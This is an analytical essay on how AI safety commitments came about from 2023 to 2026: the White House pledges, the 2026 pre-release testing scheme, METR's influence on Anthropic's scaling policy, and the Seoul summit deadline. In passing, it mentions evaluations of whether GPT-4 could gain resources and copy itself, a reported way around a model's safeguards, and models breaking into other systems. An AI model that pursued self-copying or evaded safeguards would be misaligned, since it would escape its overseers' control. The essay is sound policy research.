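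The companies' general unease about the administration may have mattered more. Reed kept a mug on his desk bearing the names of Wu, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, three critics of the big technology companies whom Biden had appointed. Khan led the Federal Trade Commission and Kanter the Justice Department's antitrust division. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had a great deal of business with the administration besides AI, and little to gain by refusing the president such mild promises. Neither Zients nor Reed described a specific threat in these interviews, and the commitments required so little that the companies could have signed without one.

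### The testing scheme of 2026

The Trump administration's attempt to examine new models before their release shows more clearly what a threat adds. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and chose to limit access to it. White House officials then briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for government testing, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. People at the leading companies said they were cooperating. The government had not yet taken any company's model off the market.

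President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have let companies submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signalled support, but Trump postponed it indefinitely while executives were on their way to the ceremony. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes calls to the president from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would work as a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. There was no similar campaign against the 2023 White House text, which did not give any agency early access.

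On 2 June, Trump signed a milder order that shortened the review to at most 30 days and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". Ten days later, after Amazon had reported a way around a model's safeguards, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls took both models off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security.

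OpenAI's next release followed within two weeks, on 26 June, when it gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The general release came on 9 July.

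This episode is better evidence of cause than anything from 2023. OpenAI cited the request, said what it would have done otherwise, and complained about the result while it was happening. The request evidently delayed the launch by about two weeks. It is less certain that OpenAI gave way because it had watched Anthropic lose two products. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank hostile to the administration, is sure that it did, and calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. It adds that the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, so OpenAI had seen the administration act against its rival before June. Axios also reported that companies, with Anthropic's experience fresh in mind, felt they had to keep the government happy. The White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Altman later called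 the process "very productive", but that is weak evidence because he would need the same officials' goodwill for the next model.

The detailed rules came about much as the 2023 text had. The National Cyber Director's office sent a draft to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that the three companies returned joint edits. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but they did not publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), critics worried that the government was quietly deciding who would get a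 head start. On 9 September a coalition asked Trump to release the text (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell how much the companies had conceded or how much their edits had weakened the draft, whereas anyone could read the 2023 commitments and see how little some of them required.

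In both years a request was enough to get the companies to join talks and make promises that required little of them at the time. OpenAI accepted an immediate commercial cost only after the government had shown, by acting against Anthropic, what it could do to a company's products. But this is only one case, and OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway. A company also has less reason to make concessions to officials if it can appeal to someone above them. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the wording of the May order when a few well-connected men persuaded the president to drop it.

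Musk and Zuckerberg, who had lobbied against the May order, signed the White House accord of 29 September, which relies on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement. Like the 2023 text, the accord left room for later laws, with a line that it "may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Musk and Zuckerberg may simply have preferred auditors they chose themselves to government testers. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems that summer, and by September it was harder for any AI company to argue that nothing needed to change.

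## Did outside researchers cause the first scaling policy?

None of the eight White House promises obliged a company to stop work on a model it could not make safe. Anthropic accepted that obligation two months later, in the first Responsible Scaling Policy, and credited the idea to a small group of researchers in Berkeley, California, now called METR. The group was then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit headed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It had no authority over any company, so if it caused the policy, it did so by persuasion.

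### How the idea took shape

The participants date the idea slightly differently. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), METR's founder said that she, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk had been asking since late 2022 what a lab could usefully promise. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), by METR's policy director, places the first version in early 2023 and names Christiano as an adviser. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, recalled in February 2026 that he had worked with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch the basic idea". These dates are consistent if the question became a definite proposal over a few months.

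Barnes's team first thought of asking each lab for a safety case, a written argument that a model is safe, for someone to review. It then turned to a common standard that would specify which safeguards every company needed after which test results. Karnofsky described the problem with such a standard in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview published on 31 July 2023. A draft rule might bar a company from building a bigger system once its model showed early signs of being able to copy itself without help. But a company can also make a model more capable by giving it better tools or a little extra training on particular tasks, so it was hard to define what the rule forbade. Karnofsky had come to think that the researchers might have to start by asking companies to outline their own tests and stopping points.

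The companies also differed too much for a single standard to suit them all. Barnes told Filan that Google already had teams and isolated machines for protecting Gmail users' data, so it could meet some security rules fairly easily. OpenAI had no such team. A standard that allowed for all such differences would have needed many complicated exceptions, and a simple one would have been much stricter than necessary. METR therefore let each lab set its own red lines and hoped that general pressure would improve them.

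The July interview is the best evidence that METR had the idea first. It came out seven weeks before Anthropic's policy, and Karnofsky described the general form the policy would take. The later recollections are weaker evidence because they come from people who already knew the idea had spread and who benefit from being credited with it. However, Karnofsky may have known in July what Anthropic was drafting, because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

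### What the designers wanted, and why they expected companies to agree

In his 2026 recollection, Karnofsky listed three goals, and said he was describing only his own thinking. The first was to get companies to build safeguards sooner. A company that had publicly tied a dangerous ability to a safeguard would hurry to build that safeguard, since falling short of its own standard would be embarrassing. The second was to make it easier for governments to require safeguards, because several large companies would already have tried them. The third was to make it easier for people to agree on whether AI was becoming dangerous, by having companies link their tests to specific dangers.

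Karnofsky did not count a voluntary halt to AI development among the main goals. He had reason to remember it that way, because he joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on the 2026 version of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause.

The documents of 2023 only partly support him. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, suggested an exception that would let a company continue if it believed that its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. In July, Karnofsky had suggested a looser exception, under which a company could go ahead once a rival came close to building an equally dangerous system.

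But METR also asked whether a developer was prepared to pause, and suggested that a policy might commit to an indefinite pause for the most extreme abilities. In December 2023 Karnofsky was calling for red lines that would force companies to halt, according to Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023). Barnes told Filan that she would probably most want to press other companies for a clear statement of when they would stop. The proposal included both the pause and the exception from the start, and its designers seem to have differed over how much the pause mattered.

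METR expected the proposal to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI and to people who thought it too early to worry. An executive who dismisses talk of AI-assisted biological weapons as nonsense can promise to hold back any model that gives a novice real help with one, since she believes no model ever will. Painter likewise argued that the policy requires nothing of the sceptics if they are right.

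This pitch understated the burden on a company that took its policy seriously, because safeguards take time to build and the company has to start before it knows whether it will need them. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) said that several teams at Anthropic, including security and red-teaming, had needed to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for level 3. Painter counts such hiring as one of the benefits. The promise did require almost nothing, at least for a while, from a company that thought the thresholds were remote and made no preparations.

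The researchers also shaped their request to suit the companies. Karnofsky said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) that in 2023 he had sensed "some energy" at AI companies to be seen as responsible and to make voluntary commitments. He and METR looked for something that would do some good and that companies might adopt. Barnes described METR collecting views on which requests would burden the labs most. In its first text, which survives in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, METR said it hoped such policies would not be "unduly burdensome".

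Karnofsky's remark about the companies' energy goes against his interest as one of the inventors, since it means that some companies already wanted to promise something. The remark makes it less likely that METR caused them to make a promise at all. It only slightly weakens the case that METR shaped what they promised, because a company that wants to look responsible has many easier ways to do so than naming the conditions under which it will stop.

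### The trail through the documents

Others besides METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities. In May 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and elsewhere, including Christiano, published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The paper argued that developers should test for such abilities and use the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. So staff at three leading labs had publicly supported testing before any company had a scaling policy. METR's proposal added a promise about what the company would do if a test went badly.

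Another 2023 proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, was a scheme for AI developers to pause together on the basis of such tests. It also describes how OpenAI gave METR's researchers early access to GPT-4, and Anthropic gave them early access to Claude and Claude 2. The researchers tested whether GPT-4 could get money and server space and copy itself. As far as they could tell, it could not, but they had not yet been able to give the model extra training for the task, as someone determined to misuse it might.

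The same danger appeared in the White House text of July 2023, in which the companies promised to test whether a model could copy itself. METR may have prompted this through its response to a US government consultation on AI accountability, which it submitted on 11 June, six weeks before the companies signed. OpenAI or Anthropic could equally have suggested it after working with METR on their own models. But people worried about self-copying programs long before 2023, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the idea came from METR by either route.

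METR publicly explained scaling policies on 26 September, a week after Anthropic published its policy. In the first sentence, METR said it had been consulting with several parties, and a footnote to that sentence cited discussions of responsible scaling by a California state senator, the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan, and Anthropic. Politicians in two countries were therefore using the phrase before its inventors had publicly explained it.

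That footnote affects how much credit the governments should get. Anthropic wrote in the policy that it was inspired by both the framework that Christiano and METR were developing and "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States. If METR had also been talking to the officials, some of the governments' influence on Anthropic came indirectly from METR. The footnote makes this plausible, but it doesn't show who used the phrase first.

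### What Anthropic took and what it added

METR listed five components of a good policy, and Anthropic's first RSP covers all of them.

| Component | METR's question | Anthropic's answer in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which abilities would make it unsafe to continue scaling? | A substantial rise in the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or success on half of a set of self-replication tasks |
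| Protections | Which safeguards are necessary to contain the risk? | Security against theft, expert red-teaming before release, and records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days |
| Evaluation | How will the company catch early warning signs? | Tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods), and every three months |
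| Response | Is the company prepared to pause? | Pause training, lock away any model that has already overshot, and plan finances so that the company can afford a pause |
| Accountability | How can others check compliance and criticise changes? | Board approval for changes, quarterly reports from a responsible officer, and publication of test results where possible |

METR published its list after helping Anthropic with the policy, and may have based the list partly on that policy. The close match between the two could therefore reflect influence in either direction.

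The self-replication tasks are better evidence. One of Anthropic's two triggers for level 3 was a model's success on these tasks, which Anthropic said it had developed in consultation with Christiano and METR, who specialised in them. If METR had studied some other danger, this trigger would very probably have been different.

Other parts of the policy came from elsewhere. Anthropic worked out its security measures with researchers who were writing a report for RAND, a policy institute, on the theft of model weights. Biosecurity experts were to help define the biological threshold. Amodei said he devised and proposed the AI Safety Levels himself and wrote several drafts of the policy from scratch.

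Anthropic's policy also left less room for exceptions than the escape clause METR had proposed. Anthropic expected to loosen its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. A footnote ruled out loosening them on the grounds that other companies' models were already dangerous. If METR had pushed a reluctant company into the policy, the clause would hardly have ended up tougher than METR's own proposal, so Anthropic's leaders must have had some convictions of their own. They may also have failed to think the clause through. Karnofsky suspects that some companies in this period made commitments they wrongly believed they would keep.

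Anthropic fell furthest short of what METR wanted on accountability. METR wanted interested parties to be able to verify that a company was keeping its promises, and it wanted opportunities for outside criticism. Anthropic's eight procedural commitments did not include an audit by an outside organisation.

### How independent were the researchers?

The people who designed the scaling policy did not work for Anthropic in 2023, but they had ties to the labs. Barnes had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. When she left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, she signed a secret agreement not to disparage the company. She told Filan that she had not understood it to forbid true and reasonable criticism, and had later more or less forgotten about it. She also still owned OpenAI shares while she was working out what labs should promise. She pledged 80% of the shares to charity and had sold them all by the end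 of 2023.

Karnofsky's ties were even closer. His wife was Anthropic's president, and her brother Dario was its chief executive. He had also directed large grants as a leader of Open Philanthropy, whose causes included AI safety. He had been on leave from the foundation since March 2023 to explore working directly on AI risk, according to the copy of the July interview on Podchaser, a podcast directory. He disclosed the marriage in both of his interviews with 80,000 Hours, and in the later one he said he was "not exactly a neutral party".

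METR needed the labs' goodwill. The companies gave it early models, credits for running them and, in some cases, help from their own researchers. It did its evaluation work with them under confidentiality agreements, so it had to ask permission before publishing what it had learned. Barnes called the work research collaboration and said nobody should think of METR as overseeing the labs, because it had no guaranteed access and no power to tell them what to do.

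Ties like these could have softened the proposal. METR dropped its common standard partly because the companies' circumstances differed. A campaigner with no friends at the labs might have kept the standard and accepted that some companies would refuse. But METR also asked for a readiness to pause, which would have been inconvenient for any company, and it listened to people who wanted more than the labs were offering. On 26 October 2023, it revised its post after readers worried that it was presenting scaling policies as a substitute for regulation. The new version warned that voluntary commitments would probably not be enough.

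The ties also make the influence harder to trace. Barnes did not know exactly when Christiano had been talking to Anthropic. Karnofsky could have discussed the idea with Anthropic's president at home, leaving no record. There is no evidence that he did, but in a circle this small, the lack of a record is very weak evidence that he didn't.

### Would Anthropic have written one anyway?

When Anthropic announced the policy, it credited the researchers with leadership in "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its approach. Six weeks later, Amodei told the summit audience that the Alignment Research Center had "initially suggested" such policies. Giving this credit also helps the company, so it is weaker evidence than an admission against Anthropic's interest would be. But Amodei claimed credit for the safety levels himself in the same speech, and he could easily have claimed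 the whole idea.

Barnes conceded to Filan that Anthropic had also been excited about making something like this happen, and that there had been "some amount of independent development". She credited METR more narrowly, with the red lines and the commitment not to scale beyond them. Someone who wanted all the credit would not have volunteered this. Her account and Amodei's agree on who contributed what, although they were talking to different audiences eight months apart.

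The time Anthropic's leaders spent on the policy also suggests that the company wanted it for its own reasons. Amodei spent 10–20% of his working time on it for three months, and another co-founder spent half of theirs. Together that is about eight or nine weeks of full-time work by two of the company's most senior people while it was racing its competitors. If the three months ran up to publication, they began around mid-June, before the White House signing. When the British government requested such policies, Anthropic replied that it had published its own because it thought they were essential and wanted every frontier developer to adopt one.

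Without METR, Anthropic would probably still have published some account of how it meant to handle dangerous models, perhaps within a year. Its leaders had the motive, it had already tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risks, and governments were beginning to ask. But the document would have been much less likely to appear as early as September 2023 or to be built around stated conditions for stopping. Anthropic could have written principles instead, or a longer list of tests without promising to act on the results, as in the White House text. METR had the most influence on the policy's content, substantial influence on its date, and the least influence on whether Anthropic would make any promise at all.

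### Why other labs took longer

METR took the same idea to other companies. Barnes said that it had been encouraging several labs and helping them manage the work. The timing of their policies suggests that a good proposal and free advice were not enough. OpenAI's came three months after Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's came eight months after, and those of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft came in February 2025, about 17 months after METR's post. In that post, METR had hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI's policy came in time, but Barnes thought it was less clear than Anthropic's about when the company would actually stop.

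METR's advice therefore depended on something else to have an effect, which at Anthropic was a chief executive willing to write drafts himself. METR also had very few people working on persuasion. Policy took up about a tenth of its effort in 2024, and Painter did most of that work. Barnes had been more involved with Anthropic's policy than with the others and had not read Google DeepMind's closely, so the companies may have received quite different amounts of help.

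By February 2025 METR was directly advising many companies, and they brought Painter practical questions. They asked whether the tests measured danger beyond what anybody could already do with a search engine, and which test should represent each threshold. They also asked whether they had the resources to put the security in place. One person told Painter that a start-up with about 30 staff might have to take everyone off research to do it. Companies with experienced security teams mostly wanted to know what their competitors had committed to. Organisations ask these questions once they have decided to write a policy, which suggests that by then METR was influencing the details more than the decision.

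METR's views were changing too. Painter said that some of the early policies had referred to self-replication, but that he had gradually become more worried about AI that could automate AI research, because once it existed, nobody could be confident about how fast other dangerous abilities would follow. Anthropic had mentioned this danger in September 2023, though only among its early guesses about level 4, and Painter remembered it as missing from the first policies. Companies rarely asked him to justify the threshold, so he was probably confirming something they already found plausible.

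In August 2025 METR released its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template with blanks that any developer could fill in and copy without permission. METR based it mainly on the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and secondarily on policies that companies had already published. A developer that adopts the template is therefore indirectly taking much of its content from European regulators.

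## Did the summits at Bletchley and Seoul cause the policies that followed?

At the end of September 2023, Anthropic was the only company with a scaling policy, although METR had proposed the idea to several. By the end of February 2025, at least eleven companies had one. In between, governments held two summits on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish a policy by a fixed date, which makes that promise easier to test than anything the companies had agreed to before.

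### The road to Bletchley

The companies helped start the summits. On 24 May 2023, two months before the White House signing, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and "voluntary actions that labs are considering". The note is a joint statement, so both sides had approved the wording, but it suggests that the three labs already had some kind of promise in mind.

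*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), reports that the three executives also argued that Britain could lead an international summit. A House of Lords committee had proposed one in 2018 without result. Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023. If this account is right, the labs encouraged the event at which a government would ask them for safety policies, so the summit was not the only cause of the policies they then published.

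Sunak made no serious legal threat, so his government had to rely on goodwill and publicity. Days before the Bletchley summit he said Britain should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", but added in the same speech that it would not "rush to regulate".

Formal talks with the companies opened on 4 September. Later that month the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to set out their policies in the nine areas listed in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Six matched areas in the White House commitments: testing, reporting, security, discovery of faults by outsiders, labels for AI-generated material, and research on risks. The three new areas were monitoring and preventing misuse of models, keeping dangerous material out of training data, and "responsible capability scaling".

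That last phrase was the British name for a scaling policy. The government had probably got the idea from the same researchers who had taken it to Anthropic. By September Paul Christiano, who helped devise the idea, was on the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their replies on 27 October, five days before the summit. Six competitors are very unlikely to have answered the same request on the same day by chance, so Donelan's request almost certainly caused them to publish these documents. It may have had much less effect on what the companies did. In *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the UK Government acknowledged that several firms were already putting capability scaling into practice.

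The government later gave a slightly different account in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), dated 9 November, saying that it had published a paper on good safety practice and that seven companies had responded by publishing their policies. The seven now included Inflection and were the same companies that had signed the first White House commitments. But the other six companies' policies came out on the same day as the paper. Although the companies may have seen drafts of it, Donelan's request in September is the more likely reason they published.

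### What did Anthropic mean by "this"?

In its reply, Anthropic came closer than any other company to saying that the British government prompted a scaling policy. It began by saying it was heartened that the government had advocated responsible capability scaling. It agreed that such a protocol was key to managing the risks and said it would like every frontier developer to adopt one. The next sentence begins "This motivated the publication" and refers to the RSP of 19 September 2023.

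"This" could refer to the government's advocacy, in which case Anthropic was crediting Britain with prompting the first scaling policy. But it more naturally refers to the sentence just before, since "this" usually points to whatever came last. On that reading, Anthropic published because it believed in such policies and wanted its rivals to follow. That also fits the rest of the reply, where Anthropic says it is adopting the policy "unilaterally" and hopes to start a "race to the top". Still, Anthropic had a reason to leave the sentence vague, because it was writing to a government that would welcome the compliment.

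The dates also favour the second reading. Donelan made her request in September, so Anthropic had at most 18 days between receiving it and publishing. Amodei had worked on the policy for three months, probably starting in June. In July, on the day of the White House signing, Anthropic had said it would share its plans for responsible scaling within weeks. It therefore didn't need a British request to publish something that autumn.

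On 19 September, the day Anthropic published its RSP, Donelan's department gave Parliament a written update on its AI policy. The update covered the talks with companies, the taskforce and the plans for the summit, but did not mention scaling policies. The shared date looks like a coincidence. If officials had arranged the publication with Anthropic, the update was an obvious place to take credit for it. The omission is only weak evidence that they had not, because ministers clear such statements in advance and may not have known which day Anthropic would publish.

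Britain may have had some indirect influence. Amodei had met Sunak in May, and Anthropic listed British policy proposals among the inspirations for the RSP. Anthropic also wrote that "this" had motivated the *publication* of the policy, so the company could have written it for its own reasons and then timed its release for the summit. The British request probably moved the date by a few weeks at most.

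### Between the summits

The replies described how each company approached safety. Six companies besides Anthropic sent one, but of those, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published a scaling policy before the Seoul summit.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework 46 days after Bletchley ended. The British request may have helped to bring it about, but Anthropic had already set an example, and the gap is too long for the timing to be strong evidence. Google DeepMind's timing is more suggestive. It published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. A day picked at random between the two summits would have had about a 2% chance of falling so close to the second. Companies like to have something to show at such events, and those signing up at Seoul were going to commit to publishing the kind of document that Google DeepMind had just released.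 The summit probably determined the week of publication but is unlikely to have done much more, since a company does not write such a framework in a few days.

The British government's 2023 request was not enough to get Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to publish scaling policies. All three answered it that October, and capability scaling was first on the government's list, but none published a scaling policy for another 15 months. All three then published one in February 2025. The same government and subject were involved at Seoul, but there the companies promised to produce a particular document by a particular date, whereas in 2023 they had only been asked to describe their policies. By February 2025 their models were also more capable and they had three rivals' policies to work from, but neither change explains why they all published in the same month.

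### Who wrote the Seoul commitments?

Britain and South Korea announced that they had "secured" the commitments from the sixteen companies (UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*). They did not say who drafted the text or what changes the companies asked for, so outsiders have to learn about the negotiation mostly from the wording.

The drafters clearly worked from the White House text. One paragraph of the Seoul commitments covers the subjects of all eight White House promises in their original order. The new part, on thresholds and what a company will do when a model reaches one, follows the scaling policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ritchie and colleagues say the commitments drew inspiration from those policies. Their employer, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is close to these events, and its director praised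 the commitments in the official press release, but the resemblance is plain without their word for it. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on an online forum at the time, summarized the agreement as "Basically the companies commit to make responsible scaling policies."

At Seoul, governments got thirteen more companies to promise a type of document that three labs had already published. The deal was attractive to those labs because their competitors were promising to do work that the three had already done.

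The text, published in full by the UK government, also gives companies considerable discretion. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times. A company must be open about how it carries out the commitments, unless this would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its risks. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. It may also define its thresholds by the setting in which people use a model, or by the safeguards already in place, without referring to the model's abilities.

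Either the companies asked for these qualifications or officials added them to avoid a refusal. OpenAI's reaction hints that the companies asked for them. Its vice-president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, said the company was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops, the part of the text that allows a signatory to change its mind.

The hosts needed an agreement as well. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that, as late as April, sceptics expected Seoul to be a diminished and largely irrelevant successor to Bletchley. The organisers had billed it as a "mini summit", and the leaders' session took place online. A list of sixteen well-known companies gave Sunak and his co-host, President Yoon Suk Yeol, something to announce on the first day. Hosts in that position have little reason to insist on stricter terms that might put off some signatories.

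### Why companies from so many countries signed

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* notes that half of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul had already agreed at Bletchley to give deeper access to their future models before release. Their decision to sign needs little explanation. The other half included Chinese, South Korean, Emirati and French companies, which the White House had never approached.

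Naver and Samsung are South Korean, and their president was hosting the summit. The text made it easier for the other companies to join by giving the British and South Korean governments no special power over them. Where it called for a signatory to consult a government about thresholds or share confidential details, it specified the "home government", meaning that of the country where the company has its headquarters. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, could therefore sign without agreeing to report to London. It was not simply following its own government, since China declined to sign the declaration that other countries adopted at Seoul.

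Signing also required no immediate action. A company could appear beside OpenAI and Google on a list of responsible developers in May and had almost nine months before its policy was due. The companies' statements in the press release are weak evidence of motive, but some indicate how seriously each company took the main promise. Nick Clegg of Meta mentioned the company's newest model, Llama 3, and argued for free access to the technology, but did not mention a safety framework. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, was encouraged that governments and industry had turned to what he called the most pressing concerns, including misinformation, data security and bias. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France, but Inflection never published one.

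### The deadline test

The companies had promised to publish their policies by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that published, apparently in date order. The last two columns of the table come from METR's December 2025 comparison and refer to the versions in force then, which for several companies were not the first.

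| Signatory | First scaling policy | Capability thresholds? | Conditions for halting development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Magic (joined later) | July 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | 2024 | No | No |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
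| Cohere | February 2025 | No | No |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | No |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Yes | No |
| Nvidia (joined later) | 2025 | No | Yes |
| IBM | None; a summary of existing practices | – | – |
| Samsung | None for severe risks; a framework for AI that runs on devices | – | – |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | None | – | – |
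| 01.AI, MiniMax (joined later) | None | – | – |

Seven of the original signatories published their first policy after the Seoul summit. Naver published in 2024, and the other six published in February 2025. If all six met the deadline, which was the opening of the Paris summit, they published in the last ten days before it. In that case, six of the seven policies (86%) came out in the final 14 days of the 265 between the Seoul announcement and the Paris summit. If publication dates had been spread evenly over that period, the share would have been about 5%.

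The result hardly depends on the exact publication dates. Painter said on 9 February that companies had been publishing over the previous two days and that he believed more would do so the next morning. If two of the six policies missed the deadline, four of the five that met it would still have come out in the last fortnight. Counting the whole of February avoids the problem, because the month makes up 10% of the time between the Seoul announcement and 28 February and contains the same six of the seven policies.

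If each company had chosen its date randomly and independently, the chance of at least six of the seven falling in the last 14 days would have been about one in seven million. That figure overstates the evidence, because the companies could watch one another and many of them were taking advice from METR. But no other explanation accounts for the clustering nearly as well. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek that winter had raised new questions about what a developer should do if dangerous models were already widely available, as Painter mentioned in the same talk, but it gave companies no reason to finish a document in the first days of February. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had no policy due, yet that same week Google DeepMind published a revision of its framework and OpenAI published a progress report.

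The Seoul deadline therefore explains when these six companies published. A written promise with a date was evidently enough, even though the French hosts had lost some interest in safety and were not keen to enforce it. They had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics.

### Would the policies have come anyway?

Companies would publish a burst of policies just before a deadline whether the deadline caused those policies or only sped up ones they were going to publish anyway. Some of the companies would have had to write one eventually. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union's code of practice asks companies that sign it to supply a safety framework, and that California's law on frameworks carries fines of up to $1 million each time a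 company violates its own framework. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would probably have faced one rule or the other within about a year, so Seoul may have brought their policies forward by months.

Even this assumes that the laws would have looked the same without Seoul. A dozen companies already had such frameworks when legislators wrote the laws, and Stelling and colleagues observe that the new laws use the frameworks as a point of reference. If only three or four had existed, legislators might have asked for something else.

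What happened after the deadline suggests that, for some companies, it affected whether they published a policy and not just when. If signatories had been working towards a policy at their own pace, a few should have published late, in the spring and summer of 2025, but none of the original signatories did. A later copy of the list kept by METR shows the same gaps as the earlier one, and they remained in December 2025, ten months after Paris. Whatever had pushed the others to publish no longer seemed to work once the deadline had passed. Cohere, G42 and Naver had less reason than the American giants to expect that a law would soon require a policy, and without Seoul they might well have published nothing. However, the companies that published may have been keener from the start, in which case the lack of late policies shows only that the reluctant companies stayed reluctant.

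### What the deadline could not secure

The three labs that had a policy before Seoul have both thresholds and conditions for halting development. Of the seven original signatories that published afterwards, five have thresholds, but only Meta, G42 and Microsoft have conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI say when they would hold back a release, which is easier to promise. The summit got these seven companies to publish policies, but it did not get most of them to promise to halt development.

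Cohere is the clearest case of a company deciding the content for itself. In the Seoul press release, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named the risks he considered most pressing, which were mostly everyday ones. Nine months later, Cohere published a policy that dealt with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code, and set no threshold for catastrophic abilities. A reader could have predicted this policy better from Gomez's statement than from the commitments alone.

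Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve published policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. These are hard standards for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But a company that matched the best of these policies on each criterion would score 54%. The signatories could therefore have written much stronger policies by borrowing from one another, but a deadline gave them no reason to do so.

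Governments had hoped to have more say over the thresholds. After Seoul, UK AISI, the testing institute that Sunak's government had set up, said its next task was to define "tomorrow's red lines" with other governments. The signatories were to take advice from their home governments where appropriate. Yet all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The companies left out any precise figures that officials may have given them.

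The promise to stop did not last either. In July 2026, a review panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). The Seoul text lets companies change their policies as long as they explain the changes publicly, so a company could loosen its policy considerably without openly breaking its commitment.

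### The companies that missed it, and the one that came early

Nine days after the Paris deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen had not fully kept the promise. It counted Meta and xAI among them, although both had published something. Mistral, a French company, had published nothing by the Paris summit.

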